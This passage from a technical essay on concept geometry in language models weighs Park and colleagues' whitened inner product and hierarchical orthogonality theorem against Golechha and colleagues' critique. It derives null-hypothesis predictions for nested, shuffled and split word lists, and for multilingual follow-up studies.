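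### Are joy and sadness causally separable?

Golechha and colleagues later reported a further argument that the authors had emailed them. The argument was that some contexts should raise the probability of both "sad" and "joy", so the two concepts are causally separable and we should not expect their vectors to point in opposite directions.

This addresses the critics' expectation of a negative value, but separable concepts should have a causal inner product of zero, and Park's estimate is ten times the yardstick. The argument also seems to use a looser test of separability than the papers, which require a word for every combination of values. Few single words name both joy and sadness. A context can also favour French and Russian words at once, even though English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable.

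Theorem 4 offers a better defence. The sadness vector represents the feature "is a sadness word", whose opposite, "is not a sadness word", covers both "bliss" and "truck". An exact sadness vector would have a dot product of zero with both words. On this view, the critics expected a negative value because they were thinking of a scale from sad to happy. The theory represents that scale as the contrast sadness⇒joy, with direction joy − sadness. The exact theory predicts a cosine of zero between sadness and joy, not a negative one, so the measured 0.22 is too high, as are the positive cosines between siblings in WordNet.

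### Steering away from sadness

Golechha and colleagues still argue that a single vector cannot steer in both directions if opposites look orthogonal, and that a transformation that makes them look orthogonal is a poor tool for studying models. Researchers often steer by adding a vector to get more of some behaviour and subtracting it to get less.

Park's two cosines allow a rough estimate of what subtracting the sadness vector would do, if each vector is close to the average of its words. The average joy word then projects on the sadness vector about a fifth as strongly as the average sadness word. Subtracting enough of the sadness vector to lower the logits of sadness words by 5 would therefore lower those of joy words by about 1 and leave those of typical other words unchanged. Joy words would become more likely relative to sadness words but less likely relative to unrelated words like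 "truck", so the model would be less likely to name any emotion, happy or sad.

Adding enough of the contrast vector joy − sadness to lower the average logit of the sadness words by 5 raises that of the joy words by about 3.6, and subtracting it does the reverse. The critics' worry is therefore justified for the vector of a single attribute, but the difference between two vectors allows steering in both directions. A user has to choose an opposite for sadness in advance, because the sadness vector does not supply one. Neither side reports running this experiment on the emotion words, and average logits would not show what happens to the probabilities of individual words.

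### Random tokens and simplices

In the abstract of the first version of the hierarchy paper, Park and colleagues also claimed that simple categorical concepts are represented as simplices, with one corner for each category. A simplex is the simplest figure with a given number of corners, such as a triangle for three or a tetrahedron for four. They illustrated the claim with three-dimensional plots, including a triangle whose corners are mammal, bird and fish. Golechha and colleagues drew the same kind of plot for the nonsense categories and also obtained simplices.

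Almost any small set of vectors forms a simplex in a space this large. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. In 2,048 dimensions, up to 2,049 points can form a simplex, and randomly placed points do so with probability one. Only a failure would be surprising, such as the fish vector lying exactly halfway between mammal and bird. Golechha and colleagues add that the figure formed by a few points has no volume in the full space, so another random vector has essentially no chance of falling inside it. Citing a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi, they argue that it would take an enormous number of categories for a random vector to fall inside. Their description of the finding as "trivially true" is fair if the claim is only that categories form simplices.

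The current version of the paper uses the term polytopes, a broader class of flat-sided figures, and leaves the proof about simplices to an appendix. In his reply, Park described the contribution as giving concept vectors a length, which makes it possible to draw such figures. He added that the words of each category should in theory be concentrated at its corner, but are slightly dispersed in practice. Concentration is a stronger claim than the existence of corners, but the estimation method also produces some concentration. In a plot of three category averages, a word used to compute one of the averages lands near that corner even if the words in the category have nothing in common.

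Another reader suspected that ChatGPT's nonsense lists were not random enough and repeated the experiment with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. The random sets also formed simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than the corners for the animal categories. The two-dimensional pattern was also less crisp than in the critics' plots. Golechha and colleagues agreed that most of the words on their list were objects or organisms, so the nonsense parent may have been a fairly coherent category of concrete things. If its 500 words shared a component of length 5, they would lie about 5.4 units along the horizontal axis instead of 2.0, which would make the pattern crisper.

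The smaller distance for random tokens would be expected if the animal words share something that random tokens do not. The average of 100 unrelated whitened words has a length of about 4.5. If the words also share a component of length 15, the figure used earlier for a typical category, the length rises to about 15.7. The corners then lie about three and a half times as far from the centre, while individual words still scatter by about one unit. The size of a category's simplex can therefore be evidence of shared meaning, but only when compared with random sets of the same number of words, because shorter lists push the corners outwards. The average of 25 unrelated words has a length of 9.1, twice that for 100. The reader did not report the distances as numbers.

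Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines. In the paper's second version, he and his colleagues added several, with random parents and shuffled words.

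## Random unembedding matrices and what whitening does to any vocabulary

In their experiment with nonsense categories, Golechha and colleagues changed the word lists but kept Gemma-2B's trained vectors. In a second experiment, they filled the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector per token, with random numbers. They then whitened the matrix and repeated the analysis. The plots showed the same right angles, and the animal categories again formed polytopes. The researchers concluded that this geometry does not emerge during training. On their conference poster, they claim more broadly that random data can give results similar to those of Park and colleagues.

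A random matrix contains no information about animals, so meaning cannot explain these plots. But the experiment does not show whether the right angles come from whitening, from high dimension, or from word lists in which every mammal is also an animal. It is a particularly weak test of whitening if the random numbers are independent and have equal variance, because whitening then barely changes the vectors and the plots would look much the same without it. For example, in a matrix of normally distributed numbers with 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, the variance along every direction before whitening is between about 0.83 and 1.19 times the average.

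The critics' case against whitening therefore depends on their mathematical argument, which treats small and large vocabularies separately.

### Six letters in six dimensions

If a model has no more tokens than dimensions, whitening makes the token vectors perpendicular and equal in length, apart from a correction for centring. Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with six tokens, the letters a to f, in six dimensions. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes". They then divide the bleggs into three kinds, "lant" (a), "nant" (b) and "blip" (c). They made these categories up, so no model could have learned them.

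Leaving centring aside, we can place each whitened letter on its own axis, with a = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and so on. The average of the three bleggs is

B = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0),

and subtracting it from a gives

a − B = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0).

The dot product of B and a − B is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. If blegg stands for animal and lant for mammal, this is the right angle that Theorem 8 predicts between a parent and the difference between child and parent. The theorem's other parts also hold. For example, B has a dot product of 1/3 with both a and b, so it is perpendicular to a − b.

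The critics themselves define the blegg vector as the sum a + b + c. With the sum, the first pair of vectors is not orthogonal, because the dot product of a + b + c with a − (a + b + c) is −2. This slip does not damage their argument, because Park and colleagues set a vector's length to the average projection of its words. That length is 1/√3 here, which turns the sum into the average.

Centring requires a correction because the centred vectors add up to zero, which perpendicular vectors of equal length cannot do. To find the correction, let X be the matrix whose k rows are the centred token vectors. The inner products between the whitened tokens are the entries of

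X Cov(γ)⁺ Xᵀ = kX(XᵀX)⁺Xᵀ,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse. An ordinary inverse does not exist, because k centred vectors span at most k − 1 dimensions. The matrix X(XᵀX)⁺Xᵀ is a projection onto the columns of X. If the original vectors are linearly independent, these columns span every list of k numbers that adds up to zero. Each whitened token then has an inner product of k − 1 with itself and −1 with every other token, so the cosine between any two tokens is −1/(k − 1).

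This cosine is −0.2 for six letters and about −0.0005 for 2,000 tokens, but B is exactly perpendicular to a − B in both cases. With six letters, the inner product of a with B is (5 − 1 − 1)/3 = 1, and by symmetry the same is true of b and c. Since B is the average of a, b and c, its inner product with itself is also 1, so its inner product with a − B is 1 − 1 = 0.

### Why any subset works

The right angle appears however many bleggs there are and however many letters the child has. Suppose a parent category has N words with perpendicular vectors of length L. Let p be the average of these vectors and c the average of any n of them.

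1. The inner product of p with a word in the parent category is L²/N, because the word is perpendicular to all the others in the average.
2. Since c is an average of such words, pᵀc = L²/N.
3. Since p is also an average of such words, pᵀp = L²/N.
4. Therefore pᵀ(c − p) = 0.

The proof uses only the fact that the child's words are all in the parent's list. The same argument, applied to three nested lists, gives the theorem's prediction for dog, mammal and animal.

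Park and colleagues derive the same identity in an appendix to the current version of their paper. Their example uses {dog, sandwich, running} as the child category, and the parent adds France, scientist and diamond. They model the whitened, shuffled vectors as independent normal draws, which are nearly perpendicular to each other and nearly equal in length when d is large. Both sides therefore agree that nested lists of unrelated words produce a right angle.

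For normal draws we can also calculate how close to zero the cosine should be. Let b be the average of the N − n parent words that are not in the child category. Then

p = (n/N)c + ((N − n)/N)b, and c − p = ((N − n)/N)(c − b).

If each coordinate of a word vector has a variance of one, c has a variance of 1/n and b has a variance of 1/(N − n), so the covariance between p and c − b is 1/N − 1/N = 0 in every coordinate. Normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so p and c − p point in independent random directions. With a random matrix, their cosine should be about as small as that of any two random directions, whatever the lists contain.

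The cosines centre on zero because the lists are nested, and whitening only reduces the scatter around zero. Without whitening, uneven variance would widen the scatter, as it does for word-pair concepts, but p and c − p would still be independent and their cosine would still average zero.

This complicates another of Park and colleagues' comparisons. They repeated the WordNet test on Gemma-2B's vectors after centring but not whitening them, and the cosines between parents and child–parent differences were no longer close to zero. They take this as support for the causal inner product, but uneven variance could scatter the cosines even if the words in each category had nothing in common. Uneven variance would explain cosines scattered on both sides of zero more easily than cosines mostly on one side.

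Golechha and colleagues suggest replacing whitening with a colouring transformation, which gives vectors a chosen covariance instead of making it the identity. This would change the scatter but would not remove the effect of nested lists.

### More tokens than dimensions

Gemma-2B has far too many tokens for all their vectors to be perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues argue that whitening can still make most of the vectors nearly perpendicular, as random vectors would be. Theorem 8 would then hold for invented categories up to errors of order 1/√d. They add, citing the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, that the number of nearly perpendicular vectors that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

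A 2,048-dimensional space can hold 256,000 nearly perpendicular vectors, but this does not show that whitening makes Gemma's token vectors nearly perpendicular. The comparison with random vectors also assumes that trained vectors behave like random ones after whitening. The following calculation avoids this assumption and does not appear in the critique or in Park and colleagues' papers.

Let g(y) be the whitened vector of token y, in a vocabulary of k tokens that span all d dimensions.

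1. Whitening makes the covariance the identity. The sum of g(y)g(y)ᵀ over the vocabulary is therefore kI, where I is the d × d identity matrix.
2. The squared inner products over all ordered pairs, including each token paired with itself, add up to the trace of (kI)², which is k²d.
3. The squared lengths add up to the trace of kI, which is kd. If all tokens are equally long, each has a squared length of d, and the self-pairs contribute kd² to the total.
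4. The other k(k − 1) ordered pairs share the remaining k²d − kd² = kd(k − d). Dividing by the number of pairs and by d² gives the mean squared cosine.

The root-mean-square cosine between different tokens is therefore

√((k − d) / (d(k − 1))).

The table applies the formula to both models and to the four-word example with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine".

| Vocabulary | Tokens (k) | Dimensions (d) | Root-mean-square cosine | Random directions (1/√d) |
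|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four words | 4 | 2 | 0.577 | 0.707 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 32,000 | 4,096 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Gemma-2B | 256,000 | 2,048 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

The formula does not depend on training, so a trained unembedding matrix and a random one of the same size must have the same root-mean-square cosine after whitening, provided that their whitened token vectors are all equally long. This value is the Welch bound, the lowest that any k vectors in d dimensions can have. The critics' description of whitening as an attempt to make the vocabulary as orthogonal as possible is therefore accurate in this average sense.

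Real token vectors differ in length. Their total is still k²d, but their root-mean-square cosine can be higher than in the table, because longer vectors contribute more to the total while the root-mean-square cosine weights every pair equally.

### What a small average leaves open

The formula fixes an average over billions of pairs but does not determine any particular angle. In the four-word example, none of the six pairs has a cosine with magnitude near 0.577. Four pairs are exactly perpendicular, and the other two, "king" with "reine" and "queen" with "roi", point in opposite directions.

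The average also ignores the signs of the cosines, which matter a great deal when researchers average many words to estimate a concept. Imagine a category of 500 words in Gemma-2B in which every pair has a cosine of +0.022. In size, each of these cosines is typical of chance. Now split the words into two halves of 250 and average each half. The inner product of the two averages is 0.022d. Each average has a squared length of

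d(1/250 + (249/250) × 0.022) = 0.0259d,

so the cosine between them is 0.022/0.0259, or 0.85. If the individual cosines had random signs instead, they would mostly cancel, and the two averages would be nearly perpendicular. Two concept vectors can therefore be far from orthogonal even when all the word vectors behind them are nearly perpendicular to each other.

Whitening limits how much the words in a category can have in common. Suppose n words have an average projection of m on some direction. Because the vocabulary is centred, the other k − n words must average −nm/(k − n). The difference between these two averages contributes nm²/(k − n) to the variance along that direction, which whitening sets to one. So m cannot exceed √(k/n − 1), which is also the greatest possible length of the category's average vector.

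The next table compares this maximum with the typical length for a randomly chosen list, again assuming equally long tokens. The first vocabulary is hypothetical and has one more token than there are dimensions.

| Vocabulary | Typical length, 500 random tokens | Maximum length, any 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2,049 tokens in 2,048 dimensions | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| Gemma-2B | 2.0 | 22.6 |

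The ratio between the two lengths is √((k − 1)/d), whatever the size of the list. In the hypothetical vocabulary the ratio is one, so the average of 500 animal words is as long as the average of 500 random words. Whitening has removed every difference between a real category and an invented one, as in the six-letter example. In Gemma-2B the ratio is about 11, so the average of a real category can be much longer than the average of a random list.

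The six-letter example is an extreme case rather than a small-scale model of Gemma. It proves that a hierarchy can satisfy Theorem 8 without having any meaning, but not that whitening a large vocabulary removes the traces of meaning. Whether any remain in Gemma-2B has to be measured.

### Are the results trivial?

In their abstract, Golechha and colleagues call both the orthogonality results and the polytopes trivial. An untrained matrix reproduces both the two-dimensional plots and the polytopes, so neither shows that Gemma has learned a hierarchy.

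This conclusion does not extend to Park and colleagues' held-out test, in which animal words left out when estimating the animal vector still project strongly on it. The six-letter example fails this test. If we estimate a blegg vector from a and b alone, the third blegg, c, has a normalised projection of zero, or −0.5 with the correction for centring. A random matrix would also give an average of about zero, since nothing connects the left-out words to the others. Gemma-2B's trained vectors passed the test for most noun categories but failed it after shuffling. The whitening and the dimension were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference.

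Golechha and colleagues do not report a held-out test for their random matrix. Spelling variants and other resemblances between words may account for some of Gemma's result, but the model learned these resemblances in training, and a random matrix has none of them.

The right angles are harder to judge because they can arise in two ways. In a random matrix, a word projects on its category's average only because it is one of the words in that average. This contribution is the same for every word, so the parent is perpendicular to the difference between child and parent. In Gemma, most of a word's projection on its category comes from a component it shares with the category's other words. If 500 animal words share a component of length 10, the inner product of one of them with their average is about 104, of which 100 comes from the shared component and only 4 from the word being one of the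 500 averaged.

When the animal words share a direction, set inclusion no longer guarantees that animal is orthogonal to mammal − animal. In the earlier example, mammals projected more strongly on the animal vector than other animals did. With 250 mammals at 13 units along the shared direction, 250 other animals at 7 and no other difference between them, the cosine between animal and mammal − animal is about 0.81. A near-zero cosine in Gemma would mean that mammals and other animals extend about equally far along this direction, which would be an empirical fact about the trained model.

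The random matrix therefore shows that a right angle estimated from nested lists cannot distinguish a category whose words share a component equally from one whose words share nothing. Gemma's right angles may still be nontrivial, but a test that distinguishes the two cases has to estimate the parent and child vectors in a way that prevents set inclusion from producing the right angle.

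## Shuffled words, random parents and split word sets

The second version of the hierarchy paper, from October 2024, added controls for part (a) of Theorem 8, the claim that the animal vector is perpendicular to mammal − animal. Park and colleagues ran them on the WordNet noun categories in Gemma-2B, computing one cosine for each category:

cos(P, C − P).

Here C is the category's vector and P is the vector of its parent in WordNet. The theory predicts a cosine of zero.

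For categories with more than one parent, Park and colleagues used just one of the parents. If a parent had only one child, they merged the two, because otherwise the word lists would be almost the same and C − P would be mostly noise.

They plotted the cosines twice, once with the complete word lists and once with 70 per cent of each list. Both plots include two controls. One gives each category a randomly chosen parent, and the other shuffles the unembedding vectors among the words.

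| Vectors | Complete lists | 70 per cent of each list |
|---|---|---|
| Real words, true parent | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Real words, random parent | far from 0 | far from 0 |
| Shuffled words, true parent | close to 0 | below 0 |

The paper reports no averages or ranges for these lines. The vertical axis runs from −1 to 0.25, and the text gives only one value, −0.2, for shuffled words with 70 per cent of each list. To interpret the plots, we need to calculate what each control should give. Except for the result for complete shuffled lists, the calculations below are not from the paper.

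### Random parents

The control appears to replace the true parent with a random category R in both places, so it measures cos(R, C − R). Park and colleagues write that "a randomly selected feature is used as the parent", and the plot's title has the parent in both vectors. The result also fits this reading. If R replaced only the first P, the control would compare R with an unrelated difference such as mammal − animal, and the cosine should usually be small.

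If R and C are perpendicular, the inner product of R with C − R is −‖R‖², because R appears in both vectors. The cosine is then

−‖R‖ / √(‖R‖² + ‖C‖²).

The cosine is −0.71 if R and C are equally long, −0.32 if R is a third as long as C, and −0.95 if R is three times as long. Random parents should therefore give a wide range of negative cosines.

This changes only a little when the categories are somewhat similar. For two equally long vectors with a cosine of 0.22, the control gives −0.62. Park reported 0.68 for sadness and sadness − joy, which is the same effect with the sign reversed.

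In his reply to the critics, Park argued that this control rules out high dimension as the explanation for the right angles, and he is right about the simplest form of that explanation. Part (a) holds only if the child's projection on the parent is exactly as long as the parent, so the child must have the longer vector. Random directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, which makes the projection close to zero, so they have essentially no chance of meeting this condition.

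However, a random parent, unlike a true one, has a meaning unrelated to the child's and a word list that usually does not contain the child's words. The control therefore cannot show whether true parents give cosines near zero because of their meaning or because their word lists contain the child's words.

### Shuffled words in complete lists

Park and colleagues kept the WordNet lists but reassigned Gemma's vectors to the words at random. This removes the meaning and keeps the set inclusion. The mammal list then corresponds to an arbitrary collection of vectors, and the animal list to the same vectors and some others. As Park pointed out, this is equivalent to testing random concepts that have the same set inclusion. It repeats the critics' nonsense experiment on hundreds of categories, with measured cosines instead of two-dimensional plots.

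The cosines for the shuffled words were also close to zero, which confirms the critics' main observation. This follows from the identity for nested lists of unrelated words, which Park and colleagues derive for plain averages in Appendix G.

Shuffled mammal is still subordinate to shuffled animal under Park and colleagues' definition. They acknowledge this but write that they are interested in semantic hierarchy. The right angles found with shuffled words do not contradict Theorem 8, because the theorem applies only to categories with vector representations, and the shuffled categories failed the held-out test for having one.

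### How Park and colleagues split the lists

To break the set inclusion, Park and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 70 per cent of each category's words and estimated the category's vector from that sample alone. "Dog" might therefore be in the sample for mammal but not the one for animal.

This weakens the set inclusion without removing it, because a word in the mammal sample still has a 70 per cent chance of being in the animal sample. If the full lists have 50 and 200 words, the samples have 35 and 140, and on average 24.5 of the 35 mammals are in both, compared with none if the samples were completely separate.

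We can calculate the effect on shuffled words by assuming that each vector is a plain average, as in Appendix G, and that all word vectors are perpendicular with length L. The child has n words, the parent has N, and each sample keeps a fraction f of its list.

1. The parent's sample has fN words, so PᵀP = L²/(fN).
2. The samples have f²n words in common on average, and each contributes L²/(fn × fN) to PᵀC. The total is L²/N.
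3. Subtracting gives Pᵀ(C − P) = L²/N − L²/(fN), which is negative whenever f is less than one.
4. Dividing by the lengths of P and C − P gives a cosine of about −(1 − f) / √(N/n + 1 − 2f).

With complete lists, f is one and the cosine is zero. Sampling leaves PᵀC the same on average but increases PᵀP, because the mean of fewer unrelated vectors is longer. The inner product of P with C − P therefore falls below zero.

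If the samples have no words in common, PᵀC is zero and the cosine is −√(n/(n + N)), where n and N are now the sizes of the samples. The table compares the two designs.

| Parent's words for each child word | 70 per cent of each list | Separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | −0.33 | −0.67 |
| 2 | −0.24 | −0.58 |
| 4 | −0.16 | −0.45 |
| 10 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| 100 | −0.03 | −0.10 |

The 70 per cent design gives the paper's value of −0.2 when the parent has about 2.7 times as many words as the child, a plausible ratio for neighbouring levels of WordNet. With separate samples, the parent would need 24 times as many. The published value therefore fits the overlapping draws that Park and colleagues describe.

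The cosine of −0.2 that they call highly nontrivial in a high-dimensional space follows from estimating P and C from partly different words, and does not require any structure in the model. Chance does not explain it, because its magnitude is about nine times the random-direction benchmark of 0.022.

The table also shows that the control is weak for small categories directly below very broad ones. If the parent has a hundred times as many words as the child, shuffled words should give −0.03, which is barely distinguishable from zero, so comparing them with real words can tell us little. Separate samples would give −0.10 in this case and a larger gap everywhere else.

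### The four parts of Theorem 8 under three null hypotheses

The same method gives predictions for the other parts of the theorem. The values in the next table are for lists of 50, 200 and 800 words at successive levels, such as mammal, animal and organism, with every inner product set to its average. In Gemma-2B, individual cosines would scatter around these values by about 0.02. Theorem 8 predicts zero in every row.

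| Part of Theorem 8 | Unrelated vectors | Set inclusion, complete lists | Shuffled words, 70 per cent of each list |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) animal and mammal − animal | −0.45 | 0 | −0.16 |
| (b) animal and bird − mammal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (c) animal − plant and bird − mammal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (d) animal − organism and mammal − animal | −0.40 | 0 | −0.17 |

The column for unrelated vectors assumes separate lists of these sizes. If the vectors were equally long instead, part (a) would give −0.71 and part (d) −0.50.

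Part (b) gives zero throughout because the parent has the same average inner product with each child. With shuffled samples, every bird or mammal word is equally likely to be in the animal sample, so the inner products of animal with bird and with mammal are equal on average and cancel. Part (c) only adds a plant vector, which shares no words with either child.

A near-zero cosine for part (b) or (c) therefore cannot distinguish the theory from any of the three null hypotheses. A large cosine would still count against the theory, and it could easily occur if, for example, birds projected much more strongly on the animal vector than mammals did. Unrelated vectors do not satisfy parts (a) and (d), because one vector appears with opposite signs on the two sides of the comparison. But complete nested lists satisfy them, so these parts are informative only when the sampled lists are no longer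 nested.

Park and colleagues chose the informative parts for their WordNet tests. For part (d), they compared child − parent with parent − grandparent and found the same pattern. The cosines for real words were close to zero with both the complete lists and the 70 per cent samples. Random parents and grandparents gave values away from zero. Shuffled words gave values near zero with the complete lists and "much smaller" values with the samples. A theoretical value of −0.17 fits that description, although the paper gives no number for this plot.

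Part (d) follows from part (a), so these tests are not fully independent. The paper also reports right angles for verbs and for LLaMA-3-8B. The expected cosine for shuffled samples does not depend on the number of dimensions, so LLaMA-3 should give nearly the same values as Gemma wherever its word lists have similar proportions. Publishing the averages would make this prediction easy to check.

The evidence for parts (b) and (c) comes from the animal plots, which illustrate both, and from steering along plant⇒animal while watching mammal⇒reptile, which tests part (c). Park and colleagues used complete word lists for the plots, the steering table and the heatmaps of similarity between categories, so the split does not strengthen any of those results.

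In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha and colleagues call the orthogonality results trivially true in high dimensions. This is fair for parts (b) and (c), but for part (a), nearly orthogonal random vectors would give −0.45 in this example, not zero. Their nonsense categories and random matrix satisfied part (a) because the word lists were also nested.

Park and colleagues' case depends on splitting the word sets, because real words give a different result from meaningless words in nested lists only when the sets are split. This difference is better evidence than anything in the paper's first version, and it answers the objection that nested lists produce the right angles in Gemma even when their words are unrelated.

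### What real words should give

Even if the theory were true, the split would push the cosines for real words slightly below zero. Each estimated vector is the sum of the true vector and noise from the words in its sample. All the noise in P contributes to PᵀP, but only the words in both samples contribute noise to PᵀC. The difference PᵀC − PᵀP is −(1 − f)d/(fN), or about −4.4 for a parent with 200 words in Gemma-2B.

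This is the same amount as for shuffled words, but it has less effect because the true vectors are much longer than the noise. If the true parent vector has length 15 and the true child vector differs from it by a perpendicular component of length 10, the expected cosine is −0.02 instead of −0.16. So a line slightly below zero for real words would not be evidence against the theory.

But anything the parent's words have in common makes P longer, so other resemblances between words can also bring the cosine closer to zero. Spelling variants are one such resemblance, as in the held-out test. For example, "dogs" in the mammal sample can resemble "dog" in the animal sample even if the animal sample doesn't contain "dogs".

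The next table gives estimated sizes of these effects for a child with 50 words and a parent with 200. As in the earlier estimates for held-out words, each word has four forms with pairwise cosines of 0.5, and English nouns share a component of length 3. In the last column, the child sample of 50 words and the parent sample of 200 share no words, and all forms of a word stay in the same sample.

| What the words have in common | 70 per cent of each list | Separate samples |
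|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.16 | −0.45 |
| Only spelling variants resemble each other | −0.08 | −0.45 |
| All are English nouns | −0.12 | −0.33 |
| A category that satisfies part (a) exactly | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Spelling variants alone can halve the gap between shuffled words and zero. Their expected value of −0.08 is still almost four times the random-direction yardstick, so averaging over many categories would distinguish it from −0.02. But both could look close to zero on an axis that runs from −1 to 0.25.

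The resemblance among nouns matters more when the lists are longer. If the child has 200 words and the parent has 2,000, shuffled words should give −0.10, while words with nothing in common except being nouns should give about −0.04. Near the top of WordNet, a difference between the real and shuffled lines may therefore reflect grammar more than a hierarchy of meanings.

Estimating the parent and child vectors from separate word samples would make the test much stronger, provided the parent sample still includes words from the child category in the right proportion. To test mammal and animal, one could split the mammals into two groups, estimate the mammal vector from one group, and estimate the animal vector from a mixture of the other group and the remaining animals. Leaving mammals out of the animal sample would change the category being tested, which could itself push the cosine below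 zero.

### Controls that keep more of the words' structure

A stricter shuffle would exchange vectors only between similar words. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses similar controls for probes trained on WordNet labels at 32 training checkpoints of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. One control replaces a category's tokens with random tokens matched for frequency, length in characters, vector length, the presence of a leading space and type, such as lowercase or uppercase, with looser matching when no exact match is available. Another shuffles the category labels within groups of tokens matched on the same properties.

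That paper also trains a probe on the tokens' surface properties alone, which shows how much of a category can be recognised without using the content of the vectors. Each matched control has 20 random versions per category, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/21 (about 0.048), even if the real category beats all of them. The authors therefore treat the analysis as a check for confounding.

These controls apply to probe accuracy, not to the angles in Theorem 8, but the same matching would work for angles. It would still leave some differences uncontrolled, because the token types do not distinguish nouns from verbs and the matching does not keep the forms of a word together. A more local control would shuffle concept vectors only within a small part of the WordNet tree, as *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) does for a different measure.

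None of these shuffles tests a real category placed inside a false parent. One could keep the 50 mammals and add 150 unrelated words to form a 200-word parent. The mammals would still resemble each other, and the parent's list would still include them, but the parent would no longer be a meaningful category.

This control should give a very different result from Park and colleagues' random parents. Suppose the mammals share a component of length 15 and the added words have nothing in common. Only a quarter of the parent's words have the component, so its length is 3.75 in the parent vector and 15 in the child vector. The child's projection on the parent is therefore much longer than the parent vector. The cosine between P and C − P would be about +0.68 with complete lists and about +0.53 with 70 per cent samples.

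Park and colleagues do not report a test with false parents. Adding one to the split would be useful, because it would keep the nested lists and the resemblance among the child's words, including spelling variants, and change only whether the parent is a real category.

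## Tests with concepts in several languages

Two studies from 2026 apply the whitened geometry to multilingual concepts. The first repeats the LLaMA-2 experiment's angle measurements with more languages and newer models. The second tests whether whitening helps transfer a concept from one language to another.

### Twenty-eight language contrasts

*When Language Representations Interact*, by Boris Marinov, Angira Sharma and colleagues, covers three open models: Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B. It uses four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). Pairing each language with every other gives 28 contrasts, such as English⇒French. Three non-linguistic concepts, such as male⇒female, bring the total to 31.

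Marinov and colleagues took translations from an existing lexicon for English, German, French and Spanish, and from Google Translate for the other four languages. They kept only single-token words and averaged the differences as Park and colleagues did. The paper gives neither the word lists nor their lengths, so readers cannot estimate how noisy each direction is.

As they did with LLaMA-2, the researchers projected each held-out pair onto its concept direction and compared the result with random word pairs. Male⇒female separated cleanly from the random pairs, and most language contrasts separated partially. Separation was weakest for closely related or poorly represented languages, though even the results for Dutch and Swedish were better than chance.

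The heatmap of causal inner products has 465 cells. Most pairs of contrasts that share no language have values near zero in Qwen3-4B. Marinov and colleagues concede that this "can arise in high-dimensional spaces after whitening". They base their argument on the exceptions, which they attribute to similarity between languages, spelling conventions and languages that the model represents poorly. For example, German contrasts overlap with capitalisation, as they did in LLaMA-2. The paper reports no numerical values for the cells and no heatmap for random or shuffled words.

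*Separability and Hierarchical Structure in Multilingual LLM Representations* has the same abstract, so the two titles should count as one study.

### Which cells test the theory

Of the 465 cells, 378 compare one language contrast with another. These contrasts are not causally separable, because no word can be English or French and also German or Spanish, so Park and colleagues' theory predicts little about them. The clearest tests are therefore among the 84 cells that pair a language contrast with a non-linguistic concept such as male⇒female.

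Marinov and colleagues measured orthogonality and inferred separability from it. They interpreted larger values in the heatmap as signs that two contrasts are related. Under this interpretation, the heatmap describes the model, but no value in it could be evidence against the theory.

Their explanation by linguistic similarity makes a testable prediction. Suppose each language has one vector, all the vectors are equally long, and vectors for languages from different families are perpendicular. The table shows the predicted absolute cosines between contrasts if vectors within a family are also perpendicular, and if they have a cosine of 0.3 with each other.

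| Pair of contrasts | Example | Cells | Family cosine 0 | Family cosine 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language in common | English⇒French, English⇒German | 168 | 0.50 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| None in common, both cross between families | English⇒French, German⇒Spanish | 72 | 0 | 0.30 |
| None in common, all other pairs | English⇒German, French⇒Spanish | 138 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is weak evidence about language families, since contrasts that share a language overlap whether or not family matters, and probably also share words. Comparing the second and third rows is much more informative. If family resemblance explains the exceptions, they should be concentrated in the 72 cells of the second row. Marinov and colleagues do not sort the cells this way.

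### Tokens that belong to several languages

Contrasts with no language in common can still share words. "Casa" means "house" in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, and a model that stores it as one token has only one vector for all three languages. That vector can therefore appear in both German⇒Spanish ("Haus" to "casa") and English⇒Italian ("house" to "casa").

If these two lists had 40 pairs each and ended in the same token eight times, the earlier formula for shared words would give a cosine of 0.10, even if all the token vectors were otherwise unrelated. That is five times the random-direction yardstick for Qwen3-4B, which has 2,560 dimensions. The effect would appear in the second row of the table, where we would also expect to see the effect of family resemblance. Removing every token that occurs in more than one language would separate the two explanations.

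Shared spelling may also explain why related languages have weak directions. The vector difference between Spanish "casa" and Portuguese "casa" is zero, so the pair adds nothing to the Spanish⇒Portuguese direction. Dropping such pairs would leave a shorter, noisier list.

Marinov and colleagues argue that a purely lexical explanation is unlikely because their results are consistent across contrasts and models. But the words given to all three models came from the same sources, so overlaps between the lists would largely recur in each. The agreement across models does make it unlikely that the pattern depends on one model's training.

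They also found, without using the inner product, that the Italian⇒Portuguese direction partly separated French Wikipedia contexts from Spanish ones. Whitening therefore cannot have created this overlap between the two contrasts, but shared tokens could have. "Para" means "for" in both Spanish and Portuguese, so a Spanish context where it is more likely than the Italian "per" will look more Portuguese than Italian.

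### Families as tetrahedra

Marinov and colleagues plot four Germanic languages as the corners of a tetrahedron roughly perpendicular to the vector for the whole family. They report a similar picture for the Romance languages and interpret both as signs of a hierarchy.

The tetrahedron itself is no more informative than the simplices for nonsense categories. It is orthogonal to the family vector, as in part (b) of Theorem 8 with German − Dutch in place of bird − mammal, but unrelated vectors and shuffled word lists also satisfy part (b).

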